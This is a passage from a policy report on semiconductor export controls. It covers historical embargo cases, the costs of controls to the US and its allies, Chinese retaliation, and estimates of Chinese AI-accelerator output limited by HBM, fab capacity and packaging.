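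TaihuLight has the same weakness. Dongarra's *International HPC Activities*, a 2016 survey of supercomputing, puts its cost at about $280 million, including the building and software. The machine reached 74% of its theoretical speed on the standard benchmark but only 0.3% on one that depends heavily on memory. Programs also needed extensive rewriting. Ten people worked on one atmospheric model, which grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000. A government that wanted independence from American suppliers could accept these drawbacks more easily than a company selling computing time.

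The embargo covered processors but left Chinese factories free to buy the tools for making them. The TaihuLight supercomputer's chip used a 28 nm process. Washington did not add the chip's designer or the centre that hosts the machine to the Entity List until 2021, according to ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities*.

### American satellite parts

In 1999, American law began treating all commercial satellites and their parts as weapons. Congress made the change after two American satellite makers allegedly helped China find out why its rockets had failed. The State Department then generally refused to let American satellite parts go to China, even inside European satellites sent there only for launch.

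In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising satellites with no controlled American parts, which it called "ITAR-free" after the American arms export rules. The first one built for China went into orbit in April 2005, and two more were launched or scheduled by 2008, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. Replacement therefore took about six years. European governments encouraged it from 2002 for security and commercial reasons, according to Time's *China's Takeoff in the Space Industry*.

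But the satellites had always contained controlled parts. In August 2013 Thales Alenia Space, Alcatel's successor, said that American suppliers had been misclassifying restricted hardware as ordinary commercial goods since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. Much of what looked like substitution was therefore American parts reaching China despite the controls.

The collapse of telecoms companies after 2000 also explains American satellite makers' loss of market share better than the export rules do. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, notes that American companies' share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, which campaigners blamed on the rules. The industry counts revenue in the year of launch, so no ITAR-free satellite could have affected the figures before 2005. By 2013, with the rules still in force, the American share had reached 69%. The Space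 Review disagrees, reporting that Alcatel's share doubled to over 20% between 1998 and 2004 and that American firms lost three to six contracts outside China because of the rules.

Buyers had little need to develop less advanced parts themselves. The Departments of Defense and State found in *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) that other countries already sold equivalents of many restricted items. They added that when foreign builders avoided American parts, the US government learned less about what they were making.

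### Cold War computers and machine tools

During the Cold War, the United States, Japan and most of NATO coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. The controls lasted for decades and covered computers and the equipment for making them.

In 1967 the Soviet Union and its allies announced Ryad, a family of computers modelled on IBM's 1964 System/360. Copying was supposed to save time and money, but a CIA memo, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, found the programme at least three years late, with large-scale production still years away. Ryad later reached production. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls it effectively a reverse-engineered IBM system, important to the bloc but backward by Western and Japanese standards.

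Western controls were only part of the reason. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) links changes in the controls during the 1960s to changes in Soviet technology policy. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) also cites domestic causes. Soviet engineers had started late on computer-aided design, partly because they lacked good computers for it. Officials also restricted access to computers because they feared that opponents of the regime would use them.

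East Germany tried harder than most embargoed buyers to make its own chips. In 1977 its leaders received a report that they were up to nine years behind in microelectronics (Marotz 2021, *On the way to world class*). They spent billions and turned to industrial espionage. In 1988 they presented a 1-megabit memory chip, when Western companies were already developing 4-megabit ones. *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*, a review of three books, reports that chip output rose by almost 800% in eight years while the industry stayed seven or eight years behind the United States. One explanation in the review is that the Soviet Union bought whatever East Germany made, so producers had little reason to improve. China's quota for domestic equipment in new fabs could have the same effect if officials enforce it regardless of quality.

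Soviet intelligence services also obtained Western technology, meeting more than 3,500 specific requests from Soviet industry between 1976 and 1980. About 70% of the items were under export control. But the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) concluded that the Soviet Union was still at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies. The United States led in 15 of 20 military technologies in 1990, up from 13 in 1986. The Soviet military still had many effective weapons because the state gave it priority.

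Sometimes buyers got what they needed by smuggling in a few machines. In 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to sell the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines that could cut ship propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the controllers and software. Export rules banned machines that could move along three or more axes at once. These had nine, but Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that they had two, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). A second contract covered four smaller machines, and the two contracts together were worth about $28 million. All eight machines went to a factory in Leningrad, where they made propellers that helped Soviet submarines run more quietly.

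The first four machines came with a five-year service agreement, so the Soviet Union bought expertise as well as hardware. American intelligence first learned of the sale in 1986, at least two years after the first machines were installed. Japan repeatedly denied the allegation before admitting it in mid-1987, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide to be of much use. Because the Soviet Union was able to buy the machines, the case is weak evidence of how quickly its engineers could have built them.

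### Japanese chemicals for South Korean chipmakers

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning; photoresist for EUV machines; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for displays. Japan continued to approve some shipments, and South Korea's chip factories kept running.

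Buyers found a replacement for hydrogen fluoride faster than in any of the other four cases. By January 2020 the South Korean company Soulbrain could mass-produce it at the purity chipmakers need. Japan's share of South Korean hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42% in 2018 to below 10% in 2022. Soulbrain was already purifying hydrogen fluoride and expanding its plant before Japan's restriction, which sped up that work. The restriction also gave Samsung and SK Hynix a reason to test a local product they had little need for before.

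Replacing Japanese photoresist was much slower. South Korean companies first looked to other foreign sources, including a Japanese-Belgian joint venture in Belgium. Samsung reportedly began using a South Korean EUV photoresist in late 2022, for a single production step. Japan still supplied about three-quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports that year. The government had promised about 7.8 trillion won ($6.5 billion) over seven years for research on materials, parts and equipment, so money was available for both products. But purifying a known chemical is easier than developing a secret mixture and matching it to one factory's process. Japan lifted the licensing requirement in March 2023.

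### Chinese rare earths

In 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths. It cut its export quotas by around 40% that year. In September, after a Chinese fishing boat and Japanese patrol vessels collided, it reportedly stopped shipments to Japan for about two months, though it denied imposing an embargo. By mid-2011 the prices of several rare earths had risen about tenfold.

The Australian company Lynas received $250 million from a Japanese state agency and a trading company in 2011 and began producing at its Malaysian refinery in early 2013. Molycorp spent more than $1 billion reviving the Mountain Pass mine in California. Both projects began before the crisis, which mainly brought them money and customers. Manufacturers also redesigned products to use less of the scarcest metals.

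Prices then collapsed. China dropped its quotas in January 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and its return to the market drove Molycorp, one of its main competitors, into bankruptcy that June. A new owner later reopened Mountain Pass but at first sent its ore concentrate to China for refining. New mines had cut China's share of mining to about 60% by 2020, but its share of refining stayed near 90%, so buyers still depended on China after ten years of diversification.

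### Studies that compare companies

Individual cases cannot show what a buyer would have done without the restriction. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to find out by comparing companies. They took 732 Chinese organisations from the Entity List and two related American lists, and matched 92 of them to a database of suppliers and customers. They followed companies from three years before a listing to three years after. They compared the listed companies with other Chinese companies, and the listed companies' American suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

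The listed companies lost American suppliers and gained Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing non-American suppliers also earned more after the listings, especially those in countries allied with the United States. This pattern fits ASML's rising sales to China before the Dutch restrictions.

American suppliers fared worse. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50–75% more often than similar companies, probably because they feared resale or future controls, and they did not find replacement customers elsewhere within three years. Their revenue fell 8.6% and their employment fell 6.6%. Around each announcement, their share prices fell 2.5% relative to their expected return, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier. Crosignani and colleagues multiplied this by 156 suppliers to estimate a total loss of about $130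 billion. That figure reflects investors' expectations in the first few weeks.

The results for Chinese buyers are easy to overstate. The database counts supplier relationships, so a new supplier of screws counts as much as a new supplier of processors. A listed company could replace every American supplier and still have much worse chips. The 92 matched organisations are only 13% of those listed, and are probably larger and better known than the rest. The data end in the third quarter of 2023, too early to show much about the effects of the October 2022 controls.

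Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues studied products instead of companies. They matched American controls to detailed customs codes and compared exports to China with exports to other countries between 2017 and 2021. They did not find the effect they had expected. This need not conflict with the New York Fed's result, because a rule against selling to one company may hardly change total exports of a product if other Chinese companies keep buying it.

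Patents are a third measure. Crosignani and colleagues cite Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), who found that American controls encouraged Chinese innovation that relied less on American technology. This is better evidence of effort than of success, because a company can patent a deposition method years before it can run the method reliably in a factory. Chinese local governments have also often paid companies to file patents.

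### Why some replacements came quickly

| Product | Restricted from | Replacement | Time taken | Role of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | July 2019 | South Korean product, January 2020 | 6 months | Sped up existing work |
| Rare earths | 2010 | Australian ore refined in Malaysia, 2013 | 2–3 years, for part of demand | Brought money to existing projects |
| Intel accelerators | August 2014 | Matrix-2000, about November 2017 | 3 years | Main cause |
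| EUV photoresist | July 2019 | South Korean product, late 2022 | 3–4 years, for one production step | Probably the main cause |
| American satellite parts | 1999 | "ITAR-free" satellites, 2005 | 6 years, with American parts still inside | One cause among several |
| Western computers | Around 1950 | Ryad, 1970s | Soviet bloc never caught up | One cause among several |

Prior experience had the most effect on how quickly buyers replaced restricted technology. Soulbrain already purified hydrogen fluoride, and TaihuLight's designers had already developed several generations of chips. Both seemed to respond within months because they had done the slow part of the work before the restrictions began. The time a buyer will need is therefore better estimated from when its engineers started work than from when the government imposed the ban.

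A buyer under embargo can avoid developing its own substitute by buying from sellers in other countries. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union could legally buy personal computers made in Taiwan or South Korea. In the New York Fed's data, suppliers outside the United States also gained sales. This option lasts only until those sellers' governments join the embargo, as the Netherlands did with immersion scanners.

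Tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work, explains much of the gap between hydrogen fluoride and photoresist. It also explains why Ryad took so long even though its engineers had IBM's design to follow. State money pays for this learning but cannot replace it. East Germany had money and stolen designs, but its producers had no competitors to push them and no world markets to sell in.

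Buyers who can accept poor quality need less time to replace embargoed technology. TaihuLight's operators could rewrite programs to suit slow memory, and a navy will pay a very high price for a quieter submarine. Satellite operators tolerate fewer faults because nobody can repair a part in orbit. The Chinese government may accept inefficient AI chips for military or prestige projects, but ByteDance and Alibaba have to compete with companies that use better ones.

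### How far the cases apply to AI chips

Famous embargoes are a biased sample. TaihuLight became famous because it topped a world ranking, while a laboratory that made do with old equipment would go unnoticed. Japan's restrictions are useful because they covered several products at once, so they show the slow replacement of photoresist as well as the quick success with hydrogen fluoride. A review by Bernstein Research, cited by CSIS, also starts from a fixed list, the chip targets China set in 2015. It found in 2024 that China would probably beat its targets for designing and making chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. The difficulty of each technology predicted progress better than the strictness of export controls did.

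AI chips also differ from most of the older cases in the quantity that buyers need. TaihuLight needed 40,960 processors, about a twentieth of the number of accelerators Huawei made in 2025. Eight milling machines could make the propellers for a submarine fleet because a navy needs few of them, but AI companies need more chips every year. Making enough replacement chips to build one supercomputer despite an embargo may therefore hardly affect the market for AI computing.

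China should close gaps faster than the Soviet bloc did, because it trades with most of the world, its companies compete for customers, and many of its engineers have worked for leading foreign firms. But the Cold War controls, like today's, restricted both the product and the means of making it. When Washington denied China Intel's processors in 2014, Chinese designers could still use factories full of foreign tools. Chinese factories can no longer freely add such tools for chips at 7 nm and below, so the three years that the Matrix-2000 took are probably too optimistic for an equivalent of Nvidia's Blackwell.

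## What controls cost the countries that impose them

The controls burden the countries that impose them as well as China. Governments need officials to run the controls, and companies need staff to comply with them. Those companies also lose sales. Washington must persuade or force its allies to consent, and Beijing can retaliate. These burdens differ from layer to layer, and the layer that is cheapest to police is not always the one where controls sacrifice the fewest sales or the least goodwill.

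### Officials and paperwork

BIS's budget for 2026 is about $235 million, well below the price of one of ASML's most expensive EUV machines. It covers American controls on all civilian goods with military uses, including chips. For 2027, BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. A House spending bill would grant the full sum, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

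Most of the new money would go to enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his testimony to Congress as head of BIS, Kessler asked to raise the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its officials abroad from 25 to 65. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but Cadence alone accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties that year. Income from fines will vary with a few large cases, and it will fall if the agents deter violations.

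The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in fiscal 2025, conducted in 73 countries and covering all goods. Officers posted abroad made about 88% of them, or roughly 65 checks each if there were 25 officers. At that rate, a staff of 65 could make about 4,200 checks a year.

How much those visits can cover depends on the layer. China imported 95 DUV lithography machines in 2025, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). Two officers could see all of them within a year if Beijing let them in. A million accelerators would fill 125,000 servers at eight per server. One visit to a large data centre can cover thousands of those servers, but smugglers use small resellers and short-lived companies. Visits can't account for copied design software because there is no physical item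 to inspect.

Licensing staff numbers have also not kept up with applications. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, while the office that handles them had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Applications per position therefore rose from about 114 to 174. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

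Export licence applications to BIS took 62 days on average in 2025, up from 38 in fiscal 2023. By BIS's own figures, the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the bureau's present leaders took office, though Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed them in a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The average leaves out applications that BIS has yet to decide, which is where the newer delays seem to be. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey from early 2026, 56% of exporters reported average waits of more than 180 days. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 56% of companies said that comparable licences had taken one to three months before this administration.

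More than half of the exporters in the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of delays, and 40% had hired consultants or lawyers to help them get licences. However, only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and trade associations with an interest in the result distributed the questions. Exporters also face delays on sales that don't involve China. Licences to send chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in early 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

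Companies are doing more of the checking themselves. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry, although BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, more than the year before. Nvidia announced larger export-control programmes on 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). A company of Nvidia's size can absorb the expense of such programmes far more easily than a small reseller or chip designer.

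### Sales at stake

China has been a far larger customer for toolmakers than for Nvidia or the design software companies.

| Company | Product | China's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Lithography machines | About 20% expected for 2026 |
| Applied Materials | Deposition and etching tools | 30% in the year to October 2025, down from 37% |
| Lam Research | Etching and deposition tools | 34% in the year to June 2025, down from 42% |
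| KLA | Inspection tools | 33% in the year to June 2025, down from 43% |
| Tokyo Electron | Coating, etching and deposition tools | Just over 40% in the year to March 2025 |
| Nvidia | Accelerators | 13% in the year to January 2025; probably under 5% in the quarter to October 2026 |
| Synopsys | Design software | 16% in the year to October 2024, before sales there fell by 22% |
| Cadence | Design software | 12% in 2024 |

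Critics of the controls argue that revenue from China pays for research, and that without it the United States would eventually lose its lead. Applied Materials earned about $8.5 billion in China in its 2025 financial year and spends roughly an eighth of its revenue on research. If it lost all those sales and cut research in proportion, it would spend about $1.1 billion less on research each year.

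CSIS replies that demand for tools follows demand for chips. If a Chinese fab cannot buy an advanced machine, a fab in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will need one to make the same chips. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company based its forecasts on worldwide demand for wafers, with no specific China element.

ASML's results in 2026 support that reply. China's share of its machine sales fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2025 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026. Yet ASML raised its 2026 revenue forecast from €36–40 billion to €43–45 billion, according to Kotasthane (2026), in *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal*. The midpoint rose by €6 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue ASML expected from China that year. ASML's revenue in 2022 was €21 billion.

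Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together raised their research spending from about $5.5 billion in their 2022 financial years to $7 billion in 2025. This is weak evidence of how a complete ban would affect research, because the controls left most of the Chinese market open and Chinese fabs rushed to buy ahead of the next rule. CSIS found that the three companies' sales in China grew faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024.

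By contrast, the New York Fed's study found that American suppliers of listed Chinese companies did not make up their lost sales. The two results are compatible because toolmakers sell to an industry that is expanding everywhere, while many of the suppliers in the Fed's sample had no similar growth to offset their losses. Toolmakers may not always have that growth either, and a ban would hurt their research budgets most if it coincided with a slump in chip demand.

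Whether companies can sell to other customers instead also depends on the product. Advanced accelerators and HBM are scarce, so their makers can sell elsewhere what China may not buy. Chips designed for China are harder to redirect, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion in 2025 after Washington restricted one of them, the H20. Tools for making older chips are also hard to sell elsewhere, because most of the buyers are in China. Foreign chipmakers hesitate to build factories for such chips because they fear Chinese overcapacity. Software companies such as Synopsys have no output to redirect, since losing a licence sale in China does not free up supply for another customer.

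### What allies risk

Washington can restrict design software and Nvidia's chips on its own. It needs the Netherlands and Japan to help restrict lithography tools, and South Korea to help restrict HBM. The foreign direct product rule lets it act without their consent, but BIS acknowledges in its annual report that allied controls on chipmaking tools and components still differ from its own. Washington has begun to write export controls into trade agreements, in which some partners promise to align their controls with those of the US.

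The dispute over the MATCH Act shows what happens without such a bargain. The Netherlands already requires licences to export ASML's better machines, but it objects to the bill's threat to apply American law to Dutch exports if the Dutch government does not adopt the same rules. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government called this unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives sovereignty and economic risk as the government's reasons. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with reason to play up the quarrel.

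The European Commission backed the Dutch. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that controls between allies should be "agreed not imposed", according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026). The Commission has an interest beyond ASML because a precedent for overriding one member's export decisions could apply to any European company that uses American parts.

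The MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML makes up about a quarter of the value of the Amsterdam stock exchange, and the Dutch government has committed €2.5 billion to infrastructure to help keep the company in the country. Kotasthane expects the Dutch to comply if forced, as they did with controls on earlier machines, while leaving ASML as much freedom as possible. This seems likely, because ASML could escape American law only by removing American technology from its machines, which Suri (2026), in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, considers extremely challenging.

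Forcing the Dutch to comply would still have drawbacks for the United States. Washington relies on Dutch officials to judge licence applications and investigate diversion, and they may do only the minimum for a policy they opposed. Companies also have a reason to depend less on the United States. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers were already requiring toolmakers to keep American citizens out of their supply chains. Alcatel tried to build satellites without American parts for the same reason.

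Japan could lose more sales, at least as a share of its leading toolmaker's revenue, and it also depends on Chinese minerals. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened to retaliate if Japan tightened its controls on tools, and that Toyota was worried about its supply of minerals for making cars.

South Korea is exposed through the large memory factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. In September 2025 BIS withdrew the standing permission that had let these factories receive American tools without individual licences, and it now controls their capacity and level of technology. Washington can put pressure on Seoul by withholding the tools, and Beijing can do so by interfering with the factories or with the companies' sales in China. South Korea therefore has good reason to resist new restrictions on HBM.

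### China's counter-restrictions

China has chokepoints of its own. It produces about 98% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, and about 60% of its germanium, which is used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its controls on immersion machines, China announced that exports of both metals would need licences. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted HBM and more tools, China banned the sale of both metals to the United States.

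If a buyer got 98% of its gallium from China, losing that supply would multiply its effective price by 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, according to the price formula with an elasticity of substitution of 2. The US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese export ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by only about $3.4 billion. American industry uses little of either metal, so even a very high price adds little to total costs. China's bans did not persuade Washington to relax its controls.

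In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford stopped a factory in Chicago for a week in May. By July, Washington had lifted its ban on exporting chip-design software to China and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip there again. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the H20 had been part of the deal over magnets.

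A second round began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. This rule closely resembles the American de minimis rule but has a far lower limit. Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and both governments then suspended their new rules for a year. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* gives 10 November 2026 as the new starting date for the Affiliates Rule.

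The truce seems to have affected routine enforcement as well. In her letter, Warren says that BIS added no one to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, compared with 465 additions in 2023. The Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff, which could explain a slowdown. But she also cites a Reuters report that the administration held back more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks, which suggests the slowdown was at least partly deliberate.

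China has also retaliated against the Netherlands. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its control order in November.

Beijing's leverage has limits. In November 2026 Washington went ahead with its rule on remote access, and a week later it moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures" but named none, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Using rare earths as leverage again would also encourage buyers to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, but those take years to build, so the threat will probably remain serious into the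 2030s.

### The costs by layer

| Layer | What officials must follow | Can suppliers sell the output elsewhere? | Main governments involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Copies and customers | No | United States |
| Lithography | About 130 immersion machines a year | Mostly, but less so for older models | Netherlands and Japan |
| Other tools | Many more machines, from more companies | Mostly, but less so for older chips | United States, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea |
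| HBM | Three makers, then their distributors | Yes, while memory is scarce | South Korea and United States |
| Foundry service | A few foundries and their customers | Yes, while advanced factories are full | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Finished chips | Millions of accelerators | Yes, except versions designed for China | United States, and countries on smuggling routes |
| Rented computing | Data centres and their tenants | Yes, while accelerators are scarce | United States and host countries |

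Controls on lithography are easier to police than controls on finished chips, but diplomatically harder. The table leaves out retaliation because Beijing has not matched its response to the layer being controlled. It restricted exports of metals in response to controls on machines and memory, and exports of rare earths in response to tariffs and a rule about company ownership. A weak control can therefore provoke as much retaliation as a strong one. CSIS similarly argues that half measures drive customers away and push suppliers' factories abroad almost as much as strict controls do, for much less strategic benefit.

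## How the layers combine, and how the purpose changes the choice

By late 2026 the United States and its allies had restrictions on almost every layer, so the effect of each control depends on the others. A ban that is cheap to enforce and hard to evade can still have no added effect if a shortage of something else already limits the buyer.

### The scarcest input

An accelerator needs working processor dies, memory stacks and a slot on a packaging line. Extra dies cannot replace missing memory, so output depends on whichever input runs out first:

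accelerators = the smallest of (dies ÷ dies per chip), (stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging slots ÷ slots per chip)

A hypothetical country gets 4 million working dies, 2.4 million HBM stacks and 600,000 packaging slots a year. Each of its accelerators uses two dies, eight stacks and one slot.

| Case | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Chips the packaging allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
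| Starting point | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| A tool ban halves the supply of dies | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Smugglers bring in 800,000 stacks | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Smugglers bring in 4 million stacks | 2,000,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |

Halving the supply of dies would not reduce output, which would fall only if the ban removed more than 85% of them. But 800,000 smuggled stacks, about 6% of what Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 rule, would raise output by a third. With 4 million smuggled stacks, packaging would run out and 1.6 million stacks would go unused.

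The tool ban may still be worth having. Suppose that after three years the country makes 12 million stacks a year and can package 1.5 million chips. It would build 1.5 million accelerators with the 4 million dies it could make without the ban, but only 1 million with the 2 million dies it can make under the ban. The ban, which at first had no effect on output, now cuts it by a third. Since tool controls take years to work, a government has to impose them while the input they restrict still looks plentiful.

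Designers can also change how much of each input a chip needs. Huawei's 950PR does without HBM. The Ascend 950 series uses two processor dies of about 400 mm² each, down from about 665 mm² in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because large dies waste too much of SMIC's output. Huawei could pair less memory with each unit of processing, but it would then need more silicon from SMIC, so the shortage might only move from memory to wafers.

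### Chinese output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the arithmetic performance of 880,000 H100s. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured by performance, Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei. The gap with all American suppliers combined is wider, since Google, Amazon and AMD also design accelerators.

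Huawei cannot repeat part of that output, because the estimate includes 430,000 older 910Cs built with the last of the foreign HBM stockpile. They are faster than the 950 at arithmetic, so they supply nearly 40% of the year's computing power. Another 240,000 chips depend on Chinese HBM, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's report in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Without those 240,000, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

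Other forecasts differ in both number and cause. In December 2025 McGuire assumed Huawei would make 1 million chips in 2026 in a median case and 2 million in a high one. That would give Huawei under 3% of Nvidia's computing power in the median case and about 4% in the high one. McGuire mostly blamed Chinese fabs, which are stuck at 7 nm and have little capacity. J.P. Morgan expected Huawei to get 800,000–850,000 large dies from Chinese fabs, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. J.P. Morgan also expected 300,000–350,000 chips from Cambricon, China's second-largest AI chip designer.

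The companies' own plans were larger. The Japan Times reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips even though only about 20% of its dies worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's 7 nm capacity could sharply limit that plan.

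| Source | Chinese output in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million Huawei chips | HBM |
| McGuire | 1–2 million Huawei chips | Quality and capacity of fabs |
| J.P. Morgan, in 3DTested | 800,000–850,000 Huawei dies and 300,000–350,000 Cambricon chips | Fab capacity and HBM |
| Huawei's plan, in The Japan Times | 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies in all | Not stated |
| Cambricon's target, in Tom's Hardware | 500,000 Cambricon chips | Fab capacity, then HBM |

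Much of the disagreement about the cause is over how many wafers SMIC gives to AI chips. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and considered 20,000 a month more than enough for Huawei. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer. If only 20% of them worked, as at Cambricon, 20,000 wafers a month would still give 3.8 million dies a year, enough for 1.9 million 910Cs. Chinese HBM alone would be enough for only about 300,000. At the same yield, the 850,000 dies in J.P. Morgan's forecast would take only about 4,400 wafers a month, so that forecast implies that SMIC has much less capacity to spare.

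Controlling HBM is the better way to limit how many AI chips China can make. Controlling fabs matters more for limiting the performance of each chip, because SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) likewise finds that China cannot make either processors or memory at the quality and volume it needs.

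### How soon each control takes effect

A control on an input cannot reduce the supply of finished chips until the chips already in production have been completed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. If SMIC could not start any new wafers from January, Huawei would still receive chips until about September.

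Stockpiles add to the delay. Washington restricted HBM in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to last into 2026. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026. Two controls that Washington tightened in late 2024 therefore took more than a year to have their full effect.

| Control | Time before the buyer's supply falls | What causes the delay | Does it reduce computing power or output the buyer already has? |
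|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | Weeks to months | Notice periods | Yes, at once |
| Finished chips | Months | Deliveries under way | No |
| Foundry service | 4–12 months, or longer with a stockpile | Wafers in progress and stored dies | No |
| HBM | 1–2 years | Stored memory | No |
| Servicing of tools | 1–3 years | Spare parts and independent engineers | Yes, gradually |
| New tools | 2 years or more | Machines bought but not yet installed | No |

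Controls on finished chips work quickly because demand grows fast. If a country's computing power would have doubled every year, then after one year a complete stop to new chips leaves it with half of what it would have had, and after two years a quarter.

A tool ban has a slower effect at first. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 80,000 in 2027. A perfect ban that froze it at 60,000 would therefore leave SMIC with a quarter less capacity in 2027 than expected. Stockpiled machines would reduce that loss, and it might not affect AI chip output at all if a shortage of memory were already limiting production.

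The delays matter most to people who expect very powerful AI soon. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that policy on chip production comes too late if such systems are only a few years away. After discussion in the comments, the author accepted that export controls on chips would probably still matter. The timing supports this distinction between production policy and export controls, as long as governments also restrict chip rental.

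### When controls help or undo one another

A control on one input can limit the whole of China's chip production. But domestic production is only one way to get computing power, and the amounts from each source add up:

computing power = domestic chips + licensed imports + smuggled chips + rented chips

Closing one source sends buyers to the others. After the US restricted H20 exports in April 2025, smuggling surged and Chinese companies trained more of their models in south-east Asia.

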